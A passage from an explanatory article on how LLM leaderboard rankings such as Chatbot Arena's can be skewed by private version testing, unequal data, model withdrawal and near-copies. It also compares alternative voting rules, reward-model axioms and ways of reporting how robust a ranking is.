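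Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. Suppose a developer submits 20 identical versions of a model, and each gets 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength whose scores are already settled. Each version's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of the 20 will be about 12 points too high on average. If the versions differ in quality, the developer gains more than this, but the additional gain is not an error, because voters do prefer the chosen version.

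The size of the gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated versions of differing quality and found that testing 20 raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper says 100 points for 10 versions. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena criticized what seems to have been an earlier form of this simulation, arguing that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions vary. The objection is fair, since by a rough calculation luck would explain only about 12 of the 50 points at 3,000 votes per version. In its public reply, Arena put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points that the same calculation gives for 50 identical versions.

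Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the difference is within statistical noise because the confidence intervals overlap. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects some real difference.

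New votes gradually dilute the bias that luck adds to a score. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. If Arena then combined those votes with 3,000 from before the release, about 60% of an 11-point bias would remain, or nearly 7 points. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the bias immediately.

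By April 2026, Arena's policy marked the score of any model tested anonymously as preliminary until the model had "enough fresh votes". The policy still allowed developers to test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw versions. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to about three versions at a time.

Private versions could also affect other companies' models. Twenty-seven versions of one model are nearly clones, so if Arena counted their battles when fitting every model's scores, models that do well against them would rise. Outsiders can't measure this effect because Arena removes private battles from the data it releases.

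### Unequal exposure

The number of versions a company tests also affects how much data it receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. On some days, a single model from either company appeared in 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from Reka, a smaller developer. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often regardless of who makes them, and that any developer may test private versions if there is capacity.

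Part of the dispute was about which models count as open. Arena objected to a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and put the figure at 40.9%. The paper now gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose developers release the weights but not everything else. The total, 38.6%, is close to Arena's figure.

Access to Arena's data matters because developers can train on it. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on three data mixtures, in which Arena data made up 0%, 30% and 70%. As that share increased, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The experiment is therefore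 good evidence that developers can train for the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write, but weak evidence of how many places they would gain on the leaderboard.

### Withdrawing a model

A site can change the ranking by removing models as well as by adding them. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured this by finding the model with the most influence on the overall order, deleting it with all its votes, and refitting the rest. Oyarhoseini and colleagues did the same for teams and players in the sports data:

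| Dataset | Share of votes or games removed | Competitors that moved | Largest move, in places | Changes in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human raters | 6.2% | 28 | 10 | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Webdev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| MT-bench, human raters | 30.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NBA basketball | 0.5% | 27 | 13 | 6 |
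| ATP tennis | 24.1% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The paper describes the last column as changes in top-ten membership. That can't be right for tennis, where only nine players remained after the removal. The column probably counts the top-ten competitors that changed places.

On Chatbot Arena, 28 of the remaining 63 models moved. Most moves must have been small, because the fall in Kendall's tau corresponds to only about 29 of the 1,953 pairs changing order. Some of the movement may come from losing data, since dropping any 6% of the votes would reorder some models with close scores. A fair comparison would remove the same number of votes at random. Lost data is less likely to explain the basketball result, where removing 0.5% of the games moved 27 teams. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that the best predictor of a competitor's influence was how well it was connected to others. The team they removed may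 have linked opponents from different periods that rarely or never played each other.

Sites usually stop showing an old model but keep its past votes. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. This was true of 89% of fully open-source models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest, and the bigger problem was that developers didn't know this had happened to their models. Arena has since begun to publish a list of retired models.

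Keeping old votes can distort the ranking if the prompts change after a model leaves. Singh and colleagues show this in a simulation with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Early battles mostly use the first task and later ones mostly use the second. If D is withdrawn halfway through, the votes between B and D come mostly from the first task, where B is stronger. The final ranking then places B and C too high, and A and D too low.

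The researchers chose these numbers to produce a reversal, so the simulation shows how the problem arises but not how large it is on Arena. The prompts there did change, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

Another of their simulations is less convincing. It ranks seven models whose results follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the ranking contains errors when many pairs are never compared. But when the formula holds exactly, missing pairs only reduce precision, so more votes on the remaining pairs would fix the ranking, provided those pairs still connect all the models.

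### What counts as one model

A language model usually writes a different answer each time, even to the same prompt, so a vote compares one answer from each of two models. A model's score describes an average over its answers, most of which only one rater will see. Voting theory, in contrast, assumes that a candidate is the same for every voter.

A model's ranking also depends on the settings used under its name. Arena lets developers choose a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Changing this prompt can change the style of the same model's answers. A developer may also update a model without renaming it. If the old version won 50% of its votes against some rival and the new version wins 60%, combining equal numbers of votes from each gives 55%, which is not the win rate of either version.

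Singh and colleagues noted that nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to the public. Arena now requires developers who want a score listed before a model's public release to confirm in writing that they will release the same version. If the released version is different, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. This rule doesn't cover later updates. A site could treat these as new models, but that would add more near-copies to the list.

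Procaccia and colleagues point out that an alternative in reward modeling could be defined as a single answer, a question together with its answer, or the language model that wrote the answer. Two answers that differ by one synonym are clones under the first definition, even if they come from different language models.

### Giving similar alternatives less weight

Procaccia and colleagues propose a change to the fit that limits the effect of near-copies:

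1. Represent each alternative as a point in a space, so that alternatives that raters value similarly are close together. For text, the coordinates can come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text's meaning.
2. Give each alternative a weight w equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other alternative.
3. Multiply the weight of each comparison between x and y by w(x) × w(y), and fit the scores as usual.

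In one illustration of the weights, three alternatives at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) changes their weights to 0.34, 0.24 and 0.025, and the near-copy gets 0.395. Most of that weight comes from the third alternative, and the other two weights change only a little.

A model and its exact copy share the weight the model had alone. In the example at the start of this section, if A, B and C each start with a weight of one third, C and its copy get one sixth each. Votes against C and its copy together then count as much as votes against C did before. A returns to first place, with a weighted average of 57.5% to B's 56%.

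Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to near-copies. For any chosen limit on the change in scores, adding an alternative that is close enough to an existing one keeps the change below that limit. The proof assumes that the observed win shares equal the true ones. Merging copies before fitting is simpler, but it works only for exact copies. With near-copies, someone has to choose a cutoff, and the scores can jump when two alternatives fall just inside it instead of just outside.

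Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o-mini, which also played three kinds of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but art came first after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted fit gave roughly the same scores both times. The test used one prompt and simulated raters. The researchers chose it to illustrate the problem, and they draw no conclusion about how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

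The method has several drawbacks. The distances have to reflect what raters care about, but two answers can use nearly the same words even though one is wrong. The user must also decide how far the space extends, which determines how much of it lies closest to each alternative. An alternative with few neighbors gets a large weight, even if it is unusual only because it is bad or rarely used. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. The theory requires many comparisons for every pair, whereas a typical response in a preference dataset appears in only one. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one alternative.

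### Ranking models with a three-player game

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose a method that is meant to be unaffected by redundant prompts as well as redundant models. They treat evaluation as a three-player game. The "king" chooses a model, the "rebel" chooses a model to challenge it, and the third player chooses the prompt.

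An LLM judge compares the two models' answers, and the king receives between −1 and 1 depending on which it prefers and by how much. The rebel receives the opposite amount, but always −1 if it chooses the same model as the king. The prompt player receives the size of the king's win or loss, so it benefits from prompts that separate the two models. The method then has three steps:

1. Collect judgements for every prompt and every pair of models.
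2. Find an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Players may choose at random with fixed probabilities.
3. Rate each model by how much the king's expected payoff would change if it always chose that model while the other players kept to their equilibrium choices.

The example with A, B and C shows why copies lose their effect. Suppose there is only one prompt and a player's payoff is its share of wins minus its share of losses. In one equilibrium, the king chooses A and the rebel chooses B. The king's payoff is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Switching to B would reduce it to 0, and switching to C would reduce it to −0.34. A therefore ranks first, followed by B and C. Adding a copy of C gives neither player a better choice, so the ratings stay the same.

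The same game has another equilibrium, in which the king chooses A about 87% of the time and B the rest, while the rebel chooses B 58% of the time and C 42%. The king does equally well with A or B against this rebel, so the two models tie. The method therefore needs a rule for selecting one equilibrium.

A common approach starts from choices that are as evenly spread as possible and follows a path from there to an equilibrium. Copies affect that starting point. With two distinct options, each starts with a probability of one half. If one of them has three additional copies, spreading the probability evenly gives that option and its copies four fifths of the total. Liu and colleagues replace the usual measure of spread with one they call affinity entropy. When all options are either exact copies or completely different, the version they use in their experiments becomes

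1 − Σ X_g², summed over groups of identical options,

where X_g is the total probability of group g. This is largest when every group has the same total, however many copies it contains. For options that are only partly alike, the full formula uses a similarity between 0 and 1, based on how much their payoffs differ.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 17 models on the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Without duplicates, the equilibrium ranking differed only slightly from the Elo ranking, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. They then added up to 500 copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. By 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen a long way, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking. Gemini was rating its own answers, so this isn't good evidence that it deserved first place. The comparison between the two methods isn't affected,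 because both used the same judgements.

The method requires far more data than an ordinary leaderboard. Seventeen models form 136 pairs, so eight judgements per pair on each of 500 prompts come to 544,000 judgements. Visitors to a public site could not supply a full set of judgements for their own prompts, so the method relies on LLM judges and is subject to their biases. Liu and colleagues report that the calculations are feasible for tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models, but that much larger numbers would be difficult. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although the ranking changed gradually when the researchers added near-copies.

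Ignoring repeated prompts is also a choice about whose needs count. If a thousand people ask for help with a cover letter and one asks for a proof in topology, an average over votes gives the cover letter a thousand times the weight. The game gives weight to whichever prompts best separate the leading models, and in the experiment a small share of the prompts had most of the influence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repetition conflicts with voting theory, which treats repeated votes as evidence of what people want. Discarding repeated prompts makes sense when they come from a test designer's habits or attempts to manipulate the ranking, but if they come from a thousand separate people, it makes the ranking less useful to most of them.

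## Would another voting rule or another way of reporting give steadier rankings?

The Bradley–Terry ranking depends on how often a site compares each pair of models and on which near-copies are on the list. Some other voting rules are much less sensitive to both, but none is steadier in every respect, and some react more strongly to a few votes on a single pair.

### Counting majorities

Copeland's rule gives a model one point for every rival it beats in a head-to-head majority and half a point for every tie, then ranks the models by points. In the earlier cycle of 60% majorities, each model beats one rival, so all three tie no matter how often the site compares each pair. In the example where adding a copy of C moved B ahead of A, model A beats every other model, so it has the most points with or without the copy.

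Copies can still change the ranking when there is a cycle. If the site adds a copy of B to the 60% cycle, A gets two points for beating B and the copy. B and its copy get one and a half points each and C gets one, so A moves from a tie into sole first place.

Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority, which protects the ranking from some votes. The two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena recorded losses to much weaker models. Under Copeland's rule, such a loss matters only if it changes which of the two models has the majority. But the order can change abruptly when the win rate between two closely matched models crosses 50%.

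This is a serious weakness on a large leaderboard, where each pair has few votes. The Chatbot Arena dataset in the audits has only about 29 votes for each pair of its 64 models. Suppose the top two models beat all the others, and the leader beats the runner-up by 16 votes to 13. Dropping four of the leader's wins over the runner-up reverses their order under Copeland's rule. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a model that wins 55% of its votes against an equally well-tested rival leads by about 35 points. Closing that gap would take roughly 170 dropped votes, by the influence formula for models of similar strength, because the fit also counts results against the other 62 models.

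Majorities based on so few votes are also unreliable. A model with a 55% chance of winning each vote loses the majority of 29 decisive votes about 29% of the time. Distinguishing 55% from an even split takes about 380 decisive votes per pair, or about 470,000 for all 1,225 pairs of 50 models.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied Copeland's rule to early votes on 20 Chatbot Arena models. GPT-4 scored 19 points, Claude-v1 18, Claude Instant 17, Guanaco-33B 16 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 15. These scores are possible only if each of the five beat every model below it, so none of them was in a cycle. The scores further down follow this pattern less exactly.

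### Ranked pairs

Ranked pairs is a rule that Nicolaus Tideman designed to resist clones. It has three steps:

1. List all the majorities from largest to smallest.
2. Accept each one in turn, unless it would form a cycle with those already accepted.
3. Rank the models in the order that the accepted majorities imply.

Suppose A beats B with 70% of the vote, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 55%. The rule accepts the first two majorities and discards the third, so the ranking is A, B, C. Adding an exact copy of C leaves A ahead of B, because the copy has the same majorities as C.

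In an election where everyone ranks every candidate, measuring majorities by percentage or by number of votes gives the same result. The results can differ on a leaderboard, where a site compares some pairs more often than others. If the rule uses the margin in votes, those pairs tend to have the largest majorities. Doubling the A–B votes in the 60% cycle would then guarantee that the rule accepts A's majority over B, so B could never rank above A. Percentages avoid this, but a result of 3 votes to 0 then counts as a 100% majority and takes precedence over 600 to 400. A site using percentages would need a minimum number of votes per pair or some way to pull small samples towards 50%.

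### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over winners. Let mᵢⱼ be model i's share of the votes against model j, minus j's share. The rule chooses probabilities pᵢ such that

Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every model j.

This means no rival wins more often than it loses against a model drawn from the lottery. Such probabilities always exist, and a Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1. Khalaf and colleagues applied a method of this kind to Arena's votes, and it selected Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

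In the 60% cycle, each model gets a probability of one third. If A's share against B rises to 70%, C's probability rises to one half, and A and B get a quarter each. C gains when A does better against B because C is the only model that beats A. Adding a copy of B would split B's probability between the two and leave the other models' probabilities unchanged.

An analyst can turn lotteries into a full ranking by removing the models with positive probability, computing a new lottery for the rest, and repeating. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* did this for the same 20 models. The top six were the same as under Copeland's rule, but Koala-13B came seventh instead of tenth. The published scores suggest that one round gave WizardLM-13B a probability of 99.7% and Koala 0.3%, which was enough to put Koala ahead of every model left for later rounds.

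A random winner is more useful in training than on a leaderboard. Chatbots already choose their answers partly at random, but a company that wants to buy one model needs a definite winner. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, note that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on a game between answers, leads to the same solution as maximal lotteries.

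### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The Kemeny–Young rule chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest pairwise preferences in the votes. An exact solution becomes impractical on long lists, so Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it. They give each model a rating θ within fixed limits, such as 0 to 100, and minimize

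Σ N(a, b) / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ)), summed over all ordered pairs of models.

N(a, b) is the number of votes for a over b, and τ sets how gradual the curve is. The loss for a vote is almost 0 if its winner is rated much higher than its loser, and almost 1 if its winner is rated much lower.

This limit of 1 makes the method less sensitive than Bradley–Terry to upsets. In the Bradley–Terry fit, a result with a fitted probability of 5% adds 3.0 to the loss and one with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9, with no upper limit. The 5% upset also pulls on the scores nearly twice as hard as a vote between equally rated models. Under the new formula, an upset for which the curve's value is also 5% pulls only about a fifth as hard as a vote between equally rated models.

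Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets the highest possible rating. For a Condorcet winner c and a rival b, the two terms in the sum add up to

N(b, c) + [N(c, b) − N(b, c)] / (1 + e^((θ_c − θ_b)/τ)).

The bracket is positive for every rival, so raising c's rating always lowers the total. This holds no matter how unevenly the site samples pairs. If there is no Condorcet winner, pair frequencies can affect the order because the formula counts votes.

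The proof applies to the best possible ratings, which ordinary optimization can fail to find. Lanctot and colleagues tested their method on 12,680 sets of rankings from elections, sports and other sources. When a Condorcet winner existed, the method ranked it first in 92% to 100% of cases on lists of up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% on longer lists.

They also simulated tournaments among 20 players of known skill. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true order. Borda and maximal lotteries were among the least accurate, especially when the simulation matched players of similar skill, as leaderboard sites often do. In those matched tournaments, the ranked pairs method put about as many pairs of players in the wrong order as Soft Condorcet Optimization did.

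The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. On unseen games, the method put an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in the wrong order (38.6%), compared with 8.34 (39.7%) for both Elo and Copeland. This small advantage may be slightly exaggerated, because 8.10 was the lowest error on the test games at any point in training, and the error rose afterwards.

None of these tests used votes on language models. A more recent application, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), combines rankings of 16 candidates and treats each game as a voter. It rejects the exact Kemeny–Young ranking because 16 candidates have about 21 trillion possible orders. But a standard algorithm only has to consider the 65,536 subsets of the candidates, so computing the exact ranking is feasible.

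### No rule removes the effect of the rater mix

With only two models, all these rules choose the one with more votes, so group 1's break-even share in the earlier example with models X and Y is one third under every rule.

With more models, the rules respond differently to a change in raters. Khalaf and colleagues' example has three models and two groups of raters, English and Spanish speakers, who disagree only about models 1 and 3. The last column of the table shows the effect of reducing the share of English speakers from 60% to 40%.

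| Rule | A–B votes doubled in the 60% cycle | Copy of C added to the clone example | English share falls from 60% to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | A moves from a tie to first | B overtakes A | No change |
| Copeland | No change | No change | Model 1 moves from first to a three-way tie |
| Ranked pairs, using percentages | No change | No change | No change |
| Maximal lottery, using percentages | No change | No change | Model 1's probability falls from 100% to 45%; model 3's rises from 0 to 45% |
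| Soft Condorcet Optimization | B can no longer rank above A | No change | No change |

A steadier ranking is not always a more accurate description of raters' preferences. When the English share is 40%, ranked pairs and Soft Condorcet Optimization give the same order as Bradley–Terry, with model 3 last, although most raters prefer model 3 to model 1.

### Unanimous preferences that a reward model can reverse

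Social choice theorists have also examined reward models, which can't give every possible response its own independent score. Conitzer and colleagues made a general case for applying voting theory to human feedback in a 2024 position paper. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, then tested reward learning against two specific requirements:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers response a to response b, a must rank above b.
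- Pairwise majority consistency: if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some available reward function can produce it, the rule must choose that ranking.

Ge and colleagues assume that each response has a list of numerical features, that its reward is a weighted sum of them, and that each voter's preferences follow such a sum with the voter's own weights. They prove that fitting the reward with the Bradley–Terry formula can violate both requirements, even if every voter ranks every response and all pairs count equally. Almost any other convex loss function has the same problem.

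In a simplified version of their counterexample, three responses have two features each: a is at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Sixty percent of voters rank the responses by the sum of their features, which gives the order a, b, c. The other 40% want the first feature to be low and ignore the second, so they rank the responses c, b, a. The fitted reward gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of 0.

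If we duplicate all three responses but put the copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02), both groups find this copy 0.01 better than c, so everyone prefers it. But the fitted reward still depends mostly on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below c.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between voters limits how large the weights can become. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on how the fit sets the weights within that limit. Ranking c and its copy correctly would improve the fit very little, because the two are nearly identical.

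A more flexible reward function may not solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer and limits on their size and parameters. For linear rewards, they restore it in an idealized dataset where the differences between compared responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often, though majority consistency can still fail there. This remedy depends on choosing the right comparisons, and few existing datasets were designed to provide them.

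These failures matter most when there are few voters, because large groups of people rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A response could then be less helpful and more harmful than another and still get a higher reward. A leaderboard avoids this problem because each model has its own score. If all raters ranked all the models, the Bradley–Terry order would match the Borda order, which places one model above another whenever every rater does.

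Ge and colleagues propose a rule that meets both requirements. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some weighted sum could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The work is theoretical, and the rule requires the majority preference for every pair of responses. Users would also still have to choose the weights, because several sets can produce the same ranking of the responses in the dataset but rank new responses differently.

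### Several rankings instead of one

A site can publish separate rankings for groups that disagree, but these are less precise than a combined ranking. With ten equally large groups, the standard errors are about 3.2 times as large.

Moondra and colleagues propose a small portfolio of rankings. They fitted one global ranking to all the Arena votes and 388 others to groups of votes defined by language, language family, task or a combination of these. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a chosen threshold probability of winning. To build the portfolio, they start with the ranking that covers the most votes, then repeatedly add the one that covers the most votes not yet covered. Five rankings together covered over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold.

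The measure rewards overconfidence. If a model wins 55% of its votes against another, an accurate ranking gives it a 55% chance of winning. At a threshold of 65%, that ranking covers none of those votes, while a ranking that wrongly gives it a 90% chance covers more than half of them.

Five rankings can also cover a vote much more easily than one can, because only one of the five has to favor the winner. Five random rankings with very wide gaps between their scores would each strongly favor the winner in half of the votes, so at least one would do so in 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, of votes. The reported 96% is therefore no better than random rankings could achieve. At the 65% threshold, the procedure chose rankings from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions about specialist knowledge. Such narrow groups have few votes, which tends to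 push the fitted scores far apart.

Moondra and colleagues again used the same votes for fitting and testing. A better test would choose a ranking for each new vote in advance, using only the prompt's language and task, and compare its predicted probabilities with those of the global ranking. Measuring coverage on new votes would not fix the problem, because the random orders would cover about 97% of those too.

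They also select portfolios of language models and report that six models can cover about twice as many votes as the top six in the global ranking. But the coverage figures don't seem to be on a common scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 10.6% of votes in the list based on the global ranking but 16.2% in one of the portfolio lists, so the gain partly reflects a change in how they estimate coverage.

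### Reporting what would reverse the order

Arena's rank spreads show how much a model's rank could vary through sampling error. A site could add a second range showing each model's best and worst rank under a published list of alternative weightings. The list might include counting every rater equally, counting every language equally, or discarding ties. The extra fits take little compute, but readers would need to know that the range covers only the alternatives the site chose to test.

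A more systematic approach is to report the smallest reweighting that would reverse each adjacent pair of models. To first order, this is the score gap divided by the noise measure σ. The earlier estimate for fifty evenly matched models was 24 points per 1% of reweighting. At that rate, a 0.05% change could reverse the 1.25-point gap between fourth and fifth place in the July 2025 sample table, and closing the 44.68-point gap between first and fourth would take about 1.8%.

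These figures allow the weights to depend on who won each vote, which few realistic changes do. A site can also calculate the smallest change that gives all votes in a group the same weight:

r = gap / √(Σ_g Ψ_g² / π_g).

Here Ψ_g is the sum of the influences of group g's votes on the gap, and π_g is the group's share of all votes. As before, r is the root-mean-square change in the weights.

In the earlier example, a group that cast 100 of the 1,000 votes preferred B by 70 to 30. Its total influence was −0.084 and everyone else's was +0.084, so the formula gives r = 14%. The most efficient change raises the group's weights by 43% and lowers the others' by 5%, which gives each model 500 weighted votes.

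A site could report this number separately for languages, tasks and months. It should avoid many tiny groups, because chance differences between them make a ranking look more fragile. If every vote forms its own group, r falls to the 2% found earlier for individual votes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that a site report rankings more cautiously, delay updates or collect targeted data when robustness is low. In their experiments, adding 12 comparisons chosen by influence narrowed a model's confidence interval slightly more, on average, than adding 12 chosen by a method like Chatbot Arena's, but both reductions were below 1%. Targeted collection also changes how often the site compares each pair of models, so it can move the scores as well as make them more precise.

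They also combine several measures into one robustness score, but this hides the differences that matter most. Chatbot Arena scores 0.656 and MT-bench 0.662, although their search changed the leader by dropping only five votes from Chatbot Arena, compared with 92 from MT-bench. The scores are close because each averages robustness at the top with two other measures on which both datasets do well.

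The easiest improvement is to state the target population. A site might say that its ranking describes prompts submitted by its own visitors in September, and that it weights all pairs of models equally and all votes within a pair equally. Readers could then judge whether their needs are similar, and researchers could test whether another sample from the same population gives the same order.

### Changing what the site collects

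Huang and colleagues attribute much of the fragility they found to a low signal-to-noise ratio. They recommend richer feedback, prompts that better separate the models, and higher-quality votes.

Their example of richer feedback is asking raters how confident they are. A leaderboard could then give confident votes more weight. Confidence ratings could help with the problem, described earlier, that votes record which response someone prefers but not how strongly. But they take raters extra effort, and some people express confidence more readily than others.

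The site would also have to decide how much extra weight to give confident votes, because the ratings don't determine the right amount. Suppose A leads B by 510 votes to 490. Among the 400 confident votes, B leads by 210 to 190, and among the 600 unsure votes, A leads by 320 to 280. Doubling the weight of confident votes ties the models at 700, and any larger multiplier puts B first.

Huang and colleagues suggest filtering out uninformative prompts and sending specialist questions to suitable raters. They note that common topics on Chatbot Arena include poetry and movie recommendations, where distinguishing between the best models may be less meaningful because preferences depend on taste. They also cite research on synthetic benchmarks in which a main design goal is separability (gaps between models wide enough to remain when the data are subsampled).

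Removing prompts can make a ranking steadier but leave the prompts less diverse. Suppose that A wins 60% of votes against B on half of the prompts and 45% on the other half. A wins 52.5% overall and leads by 17 rating points, which a 5% reweighting could eliminate. If the site removes the second half, A leads by 70 points, and it takes a reweighting of about 20% to eliminate that lead. The ranking is much steadier because it no longer includes the prompts on which people preferred B. Removing prompts because raters can't tell any answers apart is easier to justify than removing them because different models win.

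Their third recommendation is to collect better votes, which could involve mediators who assess crowdsourced responses in more detail. This costs money and limits how many votes a site can collect. It also gives the mediators' tastes more influence. For example, if a site deleted every vote that an LLM judge flagged as unreasonable, its ranking would move towards the judge's own.

Filtering out unreliable raters also reweights the data, and it can change which views the data represent, as with the harm ratings described earlier. A site can reduce the risk of favoring a particular model by setting its filtering rules before seeing how they affect the ranking, applying them to every model, and publishing the scores with and without the filter.
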